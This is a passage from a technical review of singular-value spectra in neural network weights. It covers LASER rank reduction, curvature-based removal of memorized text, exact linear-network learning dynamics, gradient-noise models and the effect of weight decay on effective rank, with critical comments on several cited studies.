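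The August 2026 preprint by Manvi and Tajreen, on Gemma-2-2B, is the only study here that compares singular vectors of the whole matrix with a different decomposition of the same weights. It measures the fraction of the output's squared length that a direction captures, minus a random direction's share. In the MLP output matrix of layer 6, this averaged 0.107 for directions from column blocks, 0.016 for whole-matrix directions, and 0.001 for directions copied from single large columns. For the attention output in the same layer, it averaged 0.346 for blocks and 0.097 for the whole matrix. In the last layer's MLP output, both averaged 0.013.

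These averages count overlapping block directions repeatedly, which also made the layer 12 comparison unfair. The preprint includes a method that would avoid this. For each token, it selects up to eight directions and uses least squares to find their best joint reconstruction of the output, so a duplicate direction adds nothing. With two directions per block, the reconstruction in layer 6 explained 0.541 more of the output than random directions did. But in this test, Manvi and Tajreen compared the block directions only with random directions, not with the whole-matrix singular vectors they consider inferior.

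Their main result is that all 182 combinations of layer and matrix type passed their tests, but the thresholds were low. Block directions had to beat random ones by 0.005, or by as little as 0.002 for some matrices. A combination passed the steering test if the predicted and actual effects on token scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.05, or if their lists of the top 20 tokens had at least two in common. The first six layers were exempt from the steering test. The software also tries several block sizes and keeps the best passing result. Two of the seven matrix types failed in their original form and passed only after the researchers replaced them with versions adjusted to the model's activations, so 52 of the 182 passes are for adjusted matrices rather than the raw weights. All the results come from a single model and one sample of Wikipedia text.

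The division into blocks is partly arbitrary, because each column of an MLP output matrix belongs to one neuron and the order of the neurons has no meaning. Shuffling the neurons, and adjusting the matrices that feed them to match, affects neither the model's behaviour nor the left singular vectors of the whole matrix. But it changes which neurons share a block, and so which directions the method finds. Repeating the analysis after a few random shuffles would show which block directions still appear.

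## Interventions that remove part of a spectrum

Deleting one singular direction rarely changes a model's overall behaviour, but deleting nearly all the directions in one matrix can, and sometimes it improves the model. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) cut an MLP matrix in the last layer of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to about 1% of its maximum rank. The model then answered 24.0% of factual questions correctly, up from 13.1%. They suggest that the components with smaller singular values had added noise that hid weakly learned facts.

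### The LASER search

LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction ρ of the maximum rank to keep. It truncates the chosen matrix to rank ρd, rounded down, where d is the maximum rank, and the model is not trained afterwards. To choose the settings, Sharma and colleagues tried every combination on a labelled fifth of each dataset, took the most accurate one, and measured its accuracy on the other four fifths. The main search covered the MLP input and output matrices of every layer and seven values of ρ between 0.9 and 0.01. GPT-J has 28 layers, so this search produced 392 edited models per dataset.

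They ran the search on three models and eight datasets. In the table, the CounterFact task is to state facts such as an actress's mother tongue, HotPotQA requires longer answers, and the Bios Gender task is to state a person's gender given a short biography. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | After LASER | Edit chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | MLP input, layer 27, keep 1% |
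| GPT-J, HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | MLP input, layer 27, keep 10% |
| GPT-J, Bios Gender | 70.9% | 97.5% | MLP input, layer 14, keep 1% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 35.6% | 37.6% | MLP input, layer 28, keep 5% |
| RoBERTa, TruthfulQA | 56.2% | 56.2% | MLP input, layer 0, keep 1% |

Keeping 1% leaves GPT-J's matrix with about 40 of its 4,096 singular values. (A caption in the paper gives 4, which would be 0.1%.) On CounterFact, truncating GPT-J's early MLP layers did harm, but truncating layers from around layer 20 onward helped. Much of the attention matrices' rank could be removed without damage, but this helped little. Truncating several MLP layers by different amounts raised the CounterFact result further, to 29.2%.

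In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the search chose an MLP input matrix. In Llama-2, every chosen layer was among the last eight of 32, which fits the usual summary that LASER works on late layers. But in RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, five of the eight chosen layers were among the first four.

### What the removed components contain

For each CounterFact question, Sharma and colleagues counted the passages in GPT-J's training data that mention both the subject and the answer. The edit helped most on facts with few such passages. It also made the model about 25 percentage points more consistent across paraphrases of questions it had already answered correctly.

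They then reversed the edit, keeping only the smaller components, and tested the model on questions whose answers LASER had corrected. The model produced either a common word such as "the" or "of", or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when the question asks for a language. They hypothesize that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine to favour a generic word, and that truncation removes the conflict.

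If the removed part favours answers of the right kind, it is not noise in the sense of random matrix theory, because random numbers would not do this. The removed part is also most of the matrix, since LASER cuts far below the effective rank given by Roy and Vetterli's formula. The benefit does not depend on the SVD. Sharma and colleagues also raised accuracy on CounterFact by pruning the late MLP layers, setting the individual weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Removing a layer completely could also work better than leaving its matrix intact, although truncation did better still. These results suggest that a late layer's contribution as a whole competes with the right answer, so that weakening it by any of these methods can help.

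Results from other matrices do not support a general rule that small components are noise. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT's MLP input matrices reduced its accuracy. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for the unembedding in ten models, including some from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. At 20% of the rank, truncation by singular value raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than random truncation did, which made perplexity 1.1 to 3.5 times as high as under random truncation.

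### Generic words that compete with the answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain LASER's gains by a difference in what MLP and attention layers learn. On their account, MLP layers learn distributional associations, which are predictions that depend only on the last token, such as "the" after "in". Attention learns predictions that combine several tokens of the context, so weakening a late MLP layer reduces the associations that compete with the answer from the context.

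They tested this on a task in which they controlled both kinds of prediction. Each training sequence contains a trigger token several times, followed with equal probability by a target token, which differs from sequence to sequence, or a generic token, which is always the same. The sequence ends with the trigger, and a small two-layer transformer has to predict the next token. It can learn to predict the generic token from the trigger alone, but it has to find the target in the context.

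The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the model predicted the target with probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend only to places where the target followed the trigger. The model learned the generic token first, within a few steps.

Their first theorem explains this order in a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. Let α be the probability of the generic token and N the number of ordinary tokens. After one gradient step, the feed-forward layer scores the generic token above all others by about α times its learning rate. For attention, the margin is only about α/N times its learning rate. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly in every example, whereas untrained attention averages over the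 whole sequence, which weakens the signal. Attention can also learn the association, but only with a number of examples proportional to N. A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token, the next step shifts attention towards triggers followed by the target.

These two results explain why removing the feed-forward layer would help, but not why removing only its small components would. In the theory, the layer soon approximates a rank-one matrix that maps the trigger to the generic token. That matrix would be the layer's largest component, so truncation would keep it.

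A third theorem does concern small singular values. It covers a model without a feed-forward layer, where one matrix has to store both kinds of association. In an example with two cues, each cue is followed by its own name with probability 0.7 and by a generic word with probability 0.3. The matrix has one column per cue and rows for the first name, the second name and the generic word. With columns (2.42, −4, 1.58) and (−4, 2.42, 1.58), it gives scores that match these probabilities, and its singular values are 6.42 and 2.74. The table shows the predictions for the first cue.

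| Next word | Score, full matrix | Probability | Score, larger piece only | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 2.42 | 0.70 | 3.21 | 0.96 |
| Other name | −4.00 | 0.00 | −3.21 | 0.00 |
| Generic word | 1.58 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The larger component distinguishes the two cues. For either cue, the smaller component adds 1.58 to the generic word's score and −0.79 to each name's, so deleting it leaves mostly the correct name. Chen and colleagues prove that with continued training, the truncated model's probability for the generic word falls to zero, while the full model's stays at α. The smaller component does hold the generic association here, but the proof covers only a linear model with two cues and α between 0.2 and 0.4.

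Their experiments on language models fit the general account. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. Applying LASER to its MLP weights changed these to 3% and 30%. In 100 sentences of the indirect-object task, a checkpoint from training step 14,000 made the correct name 2.3 times as likely as "the", and LASER raised that ratio to 12.3. Pythia also learned in the same order as the small model. It predicted "the" after about ten steps but started to prefer the correct name only around step 2,000.

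However, "the" can begin a correct answer to "Madrid is located in". The unedited model continued with "the north of Spain", which gets the region wrong but names the right country, and it predicted "Spain" at once when the prompt ended in "the country of". Sharma and colleagues let GPT-J generate only one token on CounterFact, so a correct answer that begins with "the" is marked wrong. Some of the headline rise from 13.1% to 24.0% may therefore be a change in phrasing. Llama-2 could generate up to ten tokens and gained only two points, although it also differs from GPT-J in other ways.

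### How much the search contributes

Sharma and colleagues scored each chosen edit on held-out questions, so trying 392 edits does not by itself inflate the reported accuracy. But they show only that one of those edits usually helps on a given task, not that truncation removes noise in general. The search also needs many labelled examples, about 13,000 for CounterFact. A fair baseline would use the same examples to choose a better prompt or to fine-tune the model.

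Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, try to shorten the search with gradients. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix, the derivative with respect to singular value σᵢ is

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

Deleting component i changes the loss by roughly −σᵢ times the derivative of the loss with respect to σᵢ, so removing a component should help when its derivative is positive. The rule printed in the paper has the opposite sign. It selects the matrices whose twenty smallest components have the most negative derivatives, but strengthening those components should lower the loss. Twenty components are also a small sample for an edit that may remove four thousand.

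When Sreeram and colleagues searched only the five of GPT-J's 56 MLP matrices that the gradient-based rule ranked highest, they matched the full search on four of the eight datasets. The average gain fell from 8.2 to 5.7 points, mostly because they missed the best edit for Bios Gender. Searching the MLP input matrices of the last five layers would have done about as well without gradients, since these include the full search's choice for five of the eight datasets.

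The complete method also splits each matrix into blocks of rows and truncates each block separately. With gradients from 100 examples, it raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points across eight datasets, more than LASER did. That advantage comes entirely from one reasoning test, on which GPT-J's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 62.3%. On the other seven datasets, the average gain was 8.0 points, compared with 9.2 for LASER.

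The reasoning test looks suspicious. It has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". RoBERTa and GPT-J are very different models, yet both start at 37.1%, and the best edited version of GPT-J reaches 62.9%. These two accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the original models always gave one label and the edited model always gave the other. This is only a guess, because neither paper reports how often each label is correct or how often the models chose it. The accuracy of always giving the more common label would be an essential baseline. The result also depended on which examples the researchers used to choose the edit. Ordinary LASER reached 38.3% with the first fifth of the data and 62.6% with 100 random examples.

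The evidence for newer models comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested LASER on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The number of "shots" is the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3 with LASER | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
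| Llama-3.1-8B with LASER | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |

LASER helped when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt when it had four or eight, and each model scored best without LASER. The instruction-tuned version of Llama followed the same pattern. Truncation may partly replace a longer prompt, which steers the model towards the expected form of answer.

### What truncation costs

Removing part of one matrix's spectrum raises perplexity on general text only slightly. When Sharma and colleagues did this to GPT-J, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 for an MLP input matrix and to 4.9 for an MLP output matrix. The best layer to edit varies from task to task, so an edit chosen for one task may still harm another.

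Removing small singular values from every layer is far more damaging. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compresses Llama-3-8B to 90% of its parameters. Storing a square matrix as two thin factors saves 10% of its space only if 55% of its singular values are removed. When every matrix was compressed at the same rate, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 3.1% on NQOpen, which asks factual questions, and from 62.1% to 37.6% on MMLU, a broad exam. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it fell only from 81.3% to 74.6%. The loss of most factual recall is evidence against the idea that small components mainly obscure facts.

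Choosing the ranks individually avoids much of the drop in performance. The paper's selection method kept NQOpen at 19.6%. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) lowered the perplexity of a compressed Llama 3.1-70B from 7.94 under uniform compression to 4.53. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), a successor to LASER, also sets the rank layer by layer. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) selects single components by the estimated first-order change in loss, so it can keep a small component and drop a larger one.

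### Removing directions of low curvature

Ranking directions by singular value uses only the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead rank directions by loss curvature to try to separate memorized text from more general abilities. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights change.

Their method runs text through the model and records each MLP matrix's inputs a and the loss gradients g at its outputs. It averages the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ and finds the eigenvectors of both averages. Call the input eigenvectors qⱼ, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the output eigenvectors pᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of pieces

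(pᵢᵀWqⱼ) pᵢqⱼᵀ

and the estimated curvature for each piece is λᵢμⱼ. This estimate is known as K-FAC. Every output direction pairs with every input direction, so there are as many pieces as matrix entries. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

Deleting the low-curvature pieces targets memorization because different memorized passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many inputs share stay curved. This is compatible with earlier work that linked memorization to high curvature, because that work measured curvature for one example at a time.

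Merullo and colleagues edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature. They compared this edit with SVD truncation and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The table shows the share of memorized passages and historical quotations that each model still completed word for word. None of the methods used the quotations for training.

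| Edit | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Plain SVD truncation did as well as the curvature method here and raised perplexity slightly less. The curvature method did clearly better in the 1B model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for truncation. It also did better in an image classifier trained with some random labels. Both edits cut the share of memorized labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after truncation. Both methods still depend partly on labeled examples, because the researchers used known memorized text to choose which layers to edit.

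The curvature edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
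| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |

Performance fell most on arithmetic and recall from memory, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text were largely preserved. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but lowered recall and GSM8K scores much less, so edit size alone doesn't explain these losses. The gains in logic are small and could be partly chance. The comparison does not include SVD truncation, so it doesn't show whether truncation would also preserve reasoning.

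The damage can be narrow. In one maths answer, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

### Removal and the location of knowledge

If GPT-J answers a question correctly only after losing 99% of a matrix's components, that is fairly strong evidence that the information behind the answer is in the remaining weights. A drop in performance is harder to interpret. The edited OLMo-2 may do poorly at addition because the deleted directions stored memorized sums, or because a general procedure for addition needs a few precise directions that most text rarely uses. Merullo and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

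Deleting directions may also remove an ability only partly. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the curvature-edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens of memorized text, up from 6.6, and the increases were similar for the other two edits. Some of the text was therefore still in the weights, and the deleted directions were needed only to recite it from the original prompts. They also expect that further training could restore memorized text.

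The two main studies found opposite effects on rare facts. LASER helped GPT-J most with facts that were rare in its training data, whereas the curvature edit hurt OLMo-2 most on the rarer types of fact. Its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Both edits removed low-ranked directions from late MLP input matrices, but the studies differed in how they ranked directions, which model and questions they used, and the goal of the search. Running both edits on one model with the same questions, and scoring full answers instead of single tokens, would show which of these differences matters.

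## Training runs: how spectra form

The training data, the architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) can all make some singular values of a weight matrix large and others small. The final spectrum doesn't show how the values reached their sizes, so researchers try to separate these causes by solving simplified models of training and by recording the singular values of real networks as they learn.

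### A linear network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a linear network with two weight matrices, which computes y = W₂W₁x. They assumed whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction. The task then depends only on the correlations between inputs and outputs. The SVD of the correlation matrix splits the task into patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a target strength s.

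Suppose that the starting weights are small and already aligned with the patterns, so that each pattern has its own direction among the hidden units. For one pattern, W₁ has a singular value c₁ and W₂ has a singular value c₂. The network reproduces the pattern with strength a = c₁c₂, and its error is ½(s − a)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the two singular values at the rates

dc₁/dt = c₂(s − a) and dc₂/dt = c₁(s − a)

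By the product rule, da/dt = (c₁² + c₂²)(s − a). If c₁ and c₂ start equal, they stay equal, and both squares are equal to a. The growth law is therefore

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A small a at first grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, then levels off as it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half its target at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

A pattern of strength 4 takes 1.04 units of time from a₀ = 0.001, and a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.45, so the network learns strong patterns first. The law describes the product of the two layers, so the singular value in each matrix is √a, which ends at 2 for the strong pattern and 1 for the weak one. The table shows one of the matrices over training and gives its effective rank by Roy and Vetterli's formula.

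| Time | Singular value, strong pattern | Singular value, weak pattern | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.54 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

The effective rank falls and then recovers almost completely, so a low value in the middle of training may mean only that the network hasn't learned the weaker patterns yet.

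A network with a single matrix would learn the same patterns without this delay. Each pattern's strength would grow as da/dt = s − a, so from near zero both would reach half their final strength at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. The data determine the final strengths in both networks, but only the network that multiplies two matrices learns the strong pattern first.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula where its assumptions fail. They simulated a linear network with small random starting weights, in which patterns compete for hidden units, and a nonlinear network on the same task. The formula approximated both reasonably well, though they warn that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. They also show that if there are fewer hidden units than patterns, the only stable solution keeps the strongest patterns, so training arrives at the rank truncation of the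 correlation matrix.

Most networks start with much larger random weights, which already have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deep linear networks that start this way. Unlike the signal-plus-noise model, the extended theory takes into account that the learned directions depend statistically on the starting weights.

Depth can also create a gap in the curvature of the loss when neither the data nor the weights have one, so a gap in the curvature is not evidence of a gap in the weight spectrum. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, analyse deep linear networks that learn patterns of equal strength. If the singular values for these patterns start equal, they stay equal throughout training, but the curvatures still split into two groups, one larger than the other by a factor equal to the number of layers. Simulations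 with two to seven layers match this prediction.

### Training an OV matrix as two factors

The way an OV matrix splits into a value and an output matrix can determine what the model learns during training, even though the split is partly arbitrary once training is over. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, showed this with a one-layer attention model that learned facts about 80 invented people. They lived in 20 cities, four to a city, and each city had its own language. The training data included every person's city but the language of only one resident per city, and the model had to infer the language of the other 60 people.

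One version of the model had separate value and output matrices, and the other had a single OV matrix. The separate matrices were wide enough to express everything the single matrix could. Both versions reached zero loss on the training facts, but only the version with separate matrices also reached zero loss on the missing languages, about which the single matrix had learned nothing.

Of the many perfect solutions, gradient descent on a single matrix approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared singular values. When the matrix is a product of two factors, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest sum of singular values, known as the nuclear norm. This is because a component with singular value σ adds σ² to the sum of squares in a single matrix, but two factors can share it equally, with singular values of √σ each, so their squares add up to 2σ.

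As a simplified example, suppose two people live in Paris and one is known to speak French. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the residents and the rows for "Paris" and "French", so that the rows are (1, 1) and (1, x), where x is the unknown link between the second resident and French. The sum of the squared entries is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. The singular values are then 1.62 and 0.62, which add up to 2.24. When x = 1, they are 2 and 0, and their sum of 2 is the smallest for any x. Minimising the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) therefore fills in the missing fact, because the rank-one matrix has the smallest nuclear norm.

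Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model with fixed attention. With two factors, the correct language always scores higher than the other languages, by a margin that depends on how many residents have a known language. This margin is zero with one matrix.

The same tendency can produce false inferences. When the researchers fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented links between sports and music, the models extended the links to new people. The expected answer had an average rank between 0.17 and 1.28 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. But the researchers did not measure these models' singular values, so the nuclear norm is only a plausible explanation for this result.

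### Singular values under gradient noise

Networks usually train on small random batches of examples, which adds noise to every update. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (Aarts, Lucini and Park, 2024) described the effect on a weight matrix with Dyson Brownian motion, a model in which eigenvalues move randomly and repel one another. The strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Later that year, *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024) verified this relationship in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple model that learns the distribution of its data. The paper also followed a small GPT, whose spectra began with the Marchenko–Pastur shape and gained more structure by the end of training.

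The repulsion comes from noise between two directions, which pushes their singular values apart, most strongly when the values are close. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 5 and 4.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries changes its singular values to 5.06 and 4.84, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.22. With 5 and 3 on the diagonal, the same change widens the gap only from 2 to 2.01.

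Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived an equation for each singular value, assuming noise of equal strength in every direction. For an m by n matrix with m at least n, learning rate η, gradient G and noise strength D, the average rate of change of σₖ is

−η uₖᵀGvₖ + ηD [(m − n)/σₖ + Σ 2σₖ/(σₖ² − σⱼ²)]

where the sum runs over all the other singular values. The first term is the effect of learning, and the sum is the repulsion. The noise terms here correct the paper's version, which has (m − n + 1)/(2σₖ) and no factor of 2 in the sum. Noise increases the expected sum of squared entries by 2ηDmn per unit of time, and for a large matrix the printed terms give only about half of that.

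Repulsion between singular values spreads the spectrum but does not create learned structure. If a matrix starts with independent Gaussian entries and only isotropic Gaussian noise acts on it, the entries stay independent and Gaussian but their variance grows, so the spectrum remains a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and widens. Outliers have to come from the gradient or from noise that favours some directions.

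Olsen and colleagues also derived the shape at which the spectrum should settle after long training. They replaced the interactions between singular values with an average restoring force and obtained a density proportional to

σ^((m−n+1)/2) exp(−κσ²)

where κ depends on the noise and the restoring force. They describe this as a bulk with a power-law tail, but the exponential factor makes the density fall faster than any power law. The approximation also fails to describe the bulk of a strongly rectangular matrix. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, it puts nearly all the singular values within a few percent of one another, although pure noise spreads them over a factor of three. The researchers fitted the formula only to values beyond the noise edge. It roughly matched the shape there but predicted far too few values.

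The equation for individual singular values did better. The experiments used a four-layer GPT trained on Shakespeare, and small vision transformers and MLPs trained on images. The singular value histograms matched the Marchenko–Pastur law before training, showed an excess near the upper edge after 200 batches, and had a clear group of large values outside the bulk after 400. In one layer of an MLP, the predicted paths of the eight largest singular values stayed close to the measured ones until about batch 300. But the prediction algorithm uses the loss gradient at every step, so the match mainly tests the theory's account of how gradients change a spectrum. It does not show that the theory can predict what a network will learn.

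Olsen and colleagues attribute the later errors to noise that is stronger in some directions. This is likely, since they acknowledge that real gradient noise has this property, but one of their arguments is flawed. They subtracted the gradient's contribution from the measured change in a singular value, found that the remainder correlates strongly with the repulsion term, and took this as proof that the noise is not random in direction. In their equation, however, the remainder equals the repulsion plus noise, so it should correlate with the repulsion even if the noise is the same in all directions.

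### Recorded spectra in four kinds of network

The broadest set of measurements is in a chapter of Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Yunis and colleagues released this work in 2024 as *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They tracked the singular values of every weight matrix in four kinds of network.

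| Network | Task | Optimizer | Weight decay settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | classify CIFAR-10 photographs | gradient descent with momentum | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| UNet (convolutional) | generate images of digits | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | recognise speech | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Transformer | predict Wikipedia text | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |

In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. Sharp changes in VGG-16 coincided with cuts in the learning rate. The top singular vectors settled into their final directions earlier than the others. The linear theory predicts this order, although these networks are far from linear.

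The rank figures are reliable for tracking one matrix over time, but not for comparing different matrices. Yunis defines effective rank as the entropy of the singular values after normalizing them to sum to 1, omitting the exponential in Roy and Vetterli's formula, and then divides by the ordinary rank. A flat spectrum therefore scores 0.065 for a matrix of rank 64 but only 0.007 for one of rank 1,024. Some of the differences between layers in the plots may reflect matrix size.

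The linear theory also assumes that neighbouring layers are aligned, meaning that the output directions of one matrix match the input directions of the next. Yunis measured the overlap between corresponding singular vectors and found no alignment at the start of training. A weak overlap appeared among the top vectors soon afterwards, then became more diffuse. Query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them, differed from the other pairs in the transformer. Real networks thus show the same unequal growth as the linear model, but they do not meet the alignment condition that makes that model solvable, so the mechanism may differ. In Pythia language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, alignment was stronger in the larger models.

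To test which singular values mattered to the four networks' performance, the researchers deleted either the larger or the smaller half from every matrix except the last layer, at points throughout training. Each network performed almost as well without the smaller half, but much worse without the larger half. This is a coarse test of the small values. Llama-3-8B lost most of its factual recall after a similar cut, but a speech recogniser or a small text model may depend less on stored facts.

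The early stability of the top singular vectors may explain why some separately trained networks can be averaged. Yunis trained a network for a while, then continued training two copies of it on different orderings of the data. If the copies had split late enough, averaging their weights gave a network that still worked, and the two shared a few top singular vectors. Copies that could not be averaged did not share them. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with early training fixing a few main directions and leaving the rest free to differ.

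### How weight decay lowers the rank

Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion at each step, usually to keep them from growing too large. On its own it cannot change the effective rank, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. Any effect on the effective rank must come from its interaction with the gradient, which rebuilds some directions and not others.

The two-matrix linear network shows how. Adding the penalty ½λ(c₁² + c₂²) to a pattern's error changes the growth law to

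da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a)

A pattern of strength s settles at s − λ if s is greater than λ, and disappears otherwise. With λ = 1.5, the pattern of strength 4 ends at 2.5 and the pattern of strength 1 ends at zero. In a network with a single matrix, the same kind of penalty would shrink each pattern to s/(1 + λ), giving 1.6 and 0.4, so both would remain in the same proportion as before. Weight decay therefore removes weak patterns only if the network forms them from a product of matrices. In that case, the bias toward a small nuclear norm appears again, this time because of an explicit penalty.

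Measurements in the four larger networks agree with this. As Yunis increased weight decay, the effective rank fell further, and the strongest settings drove all the singular values towards zero. Moderate weight decay could improve performance on new data, and some networks still generalised at much lower rank. But how much decay a network tolerates depends on its architecture and task. Yunis suggests that language models may need a higher rank to memorise facts about rare words.

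These runs are good evidence that weight decay causes low rank, because the researchers varied weight decay while keeping the network and task the same. The runs are weaker evidence that low rank causes good generalisation, because weight decay also shrinks the weights and changes how quickly the network learns, and either could affect performance.

### What the data contribute

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Yunis reproduced this in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and in a 12-layer MLP that classified digits. In both networks, the improvement coincided with a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices. Yunis varied the amount of data and the weight decay across the transformer runs.

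| Share of examples used in training | Weight decay | Performance on new examples | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | stayed poor | no fall |
| 30% | 1.0 | improved late and suddenly | fell at the same time |
| 70% | none | improved gradually | became low |
| 90% | none | good without a long delay | low from early on |

When data were scarce, training led to a low-rank solution only with weight decay. With enough examples, the structure of the task was sufficient to produce one without it. The timing doesn't show whether the fall in rank caused the improvement, since both could result from the network learning a general rule for addition.

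According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), DeMoss and colleagues (2024) induced grokking by penalising the entropy of the singular values. Truong and colleagues studied activations. In ten transformer runs, the spectrum of the activation covariance became concentrated an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised, and preventing this concentration delayed generalisation. But MLPs showed the same concentration without grokking, so a concentrated activation spectrum is not enough to produce grokking. These findings may not hold for weight spectra, because a network can reorganise its activations without a proportional change in the spectrum of its weights.

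The clearest test of how data affects the spectra is to change only the labels. Yunis trained an MLP on images with either their true labels or random ones, using a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Both versions reached zero training error, but the middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. Their singular vectors also stayed aligned with those of neighbouring layers, whereas with random labels the alignment appeared and then faded. A VGG and an LSTM showed similar but weaker effects, though the LSTM never fitted the random labels perfectly.

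The linear theory suggests that the difference in rank comes from the correlations between inputs and outputs. True labels create strong correlations because images of the same class have features in common. With random labels, the correlations are due to chance, so no pattern is much stronger than the rest and the network has to learn many weak ones. The architecture and optimizer were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference. However, random labels also take longer to learn, and part of the difference could come from how far the weights moved. Comparing the two runs after equal amounts of weight change would test this.

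### What the optimizer contributes

The optimizer's effect is harder to isolate. In the comparison of four networks, only VGG-16 used gradient descent with momentum, so any difference from the AdamW runs could also be due to the architecture or the task. Yunis mentions the optimizer as a possible reason strong weight decay made singular values collapse earlier in some networks, but did not train the same network with both optimizers.

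When Olsen and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 in vision transformers, the gap between the largest and the median singular value widened in every layer, most of all in MLP output matrices. Above a certain rate, the gap narrowed again. They attribute the widening to stronger noise, but a higher learning rate also moves the weights further along the gradient in the same number of steps. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate could help separate these explanations, because it would alter the noise but not the average step.

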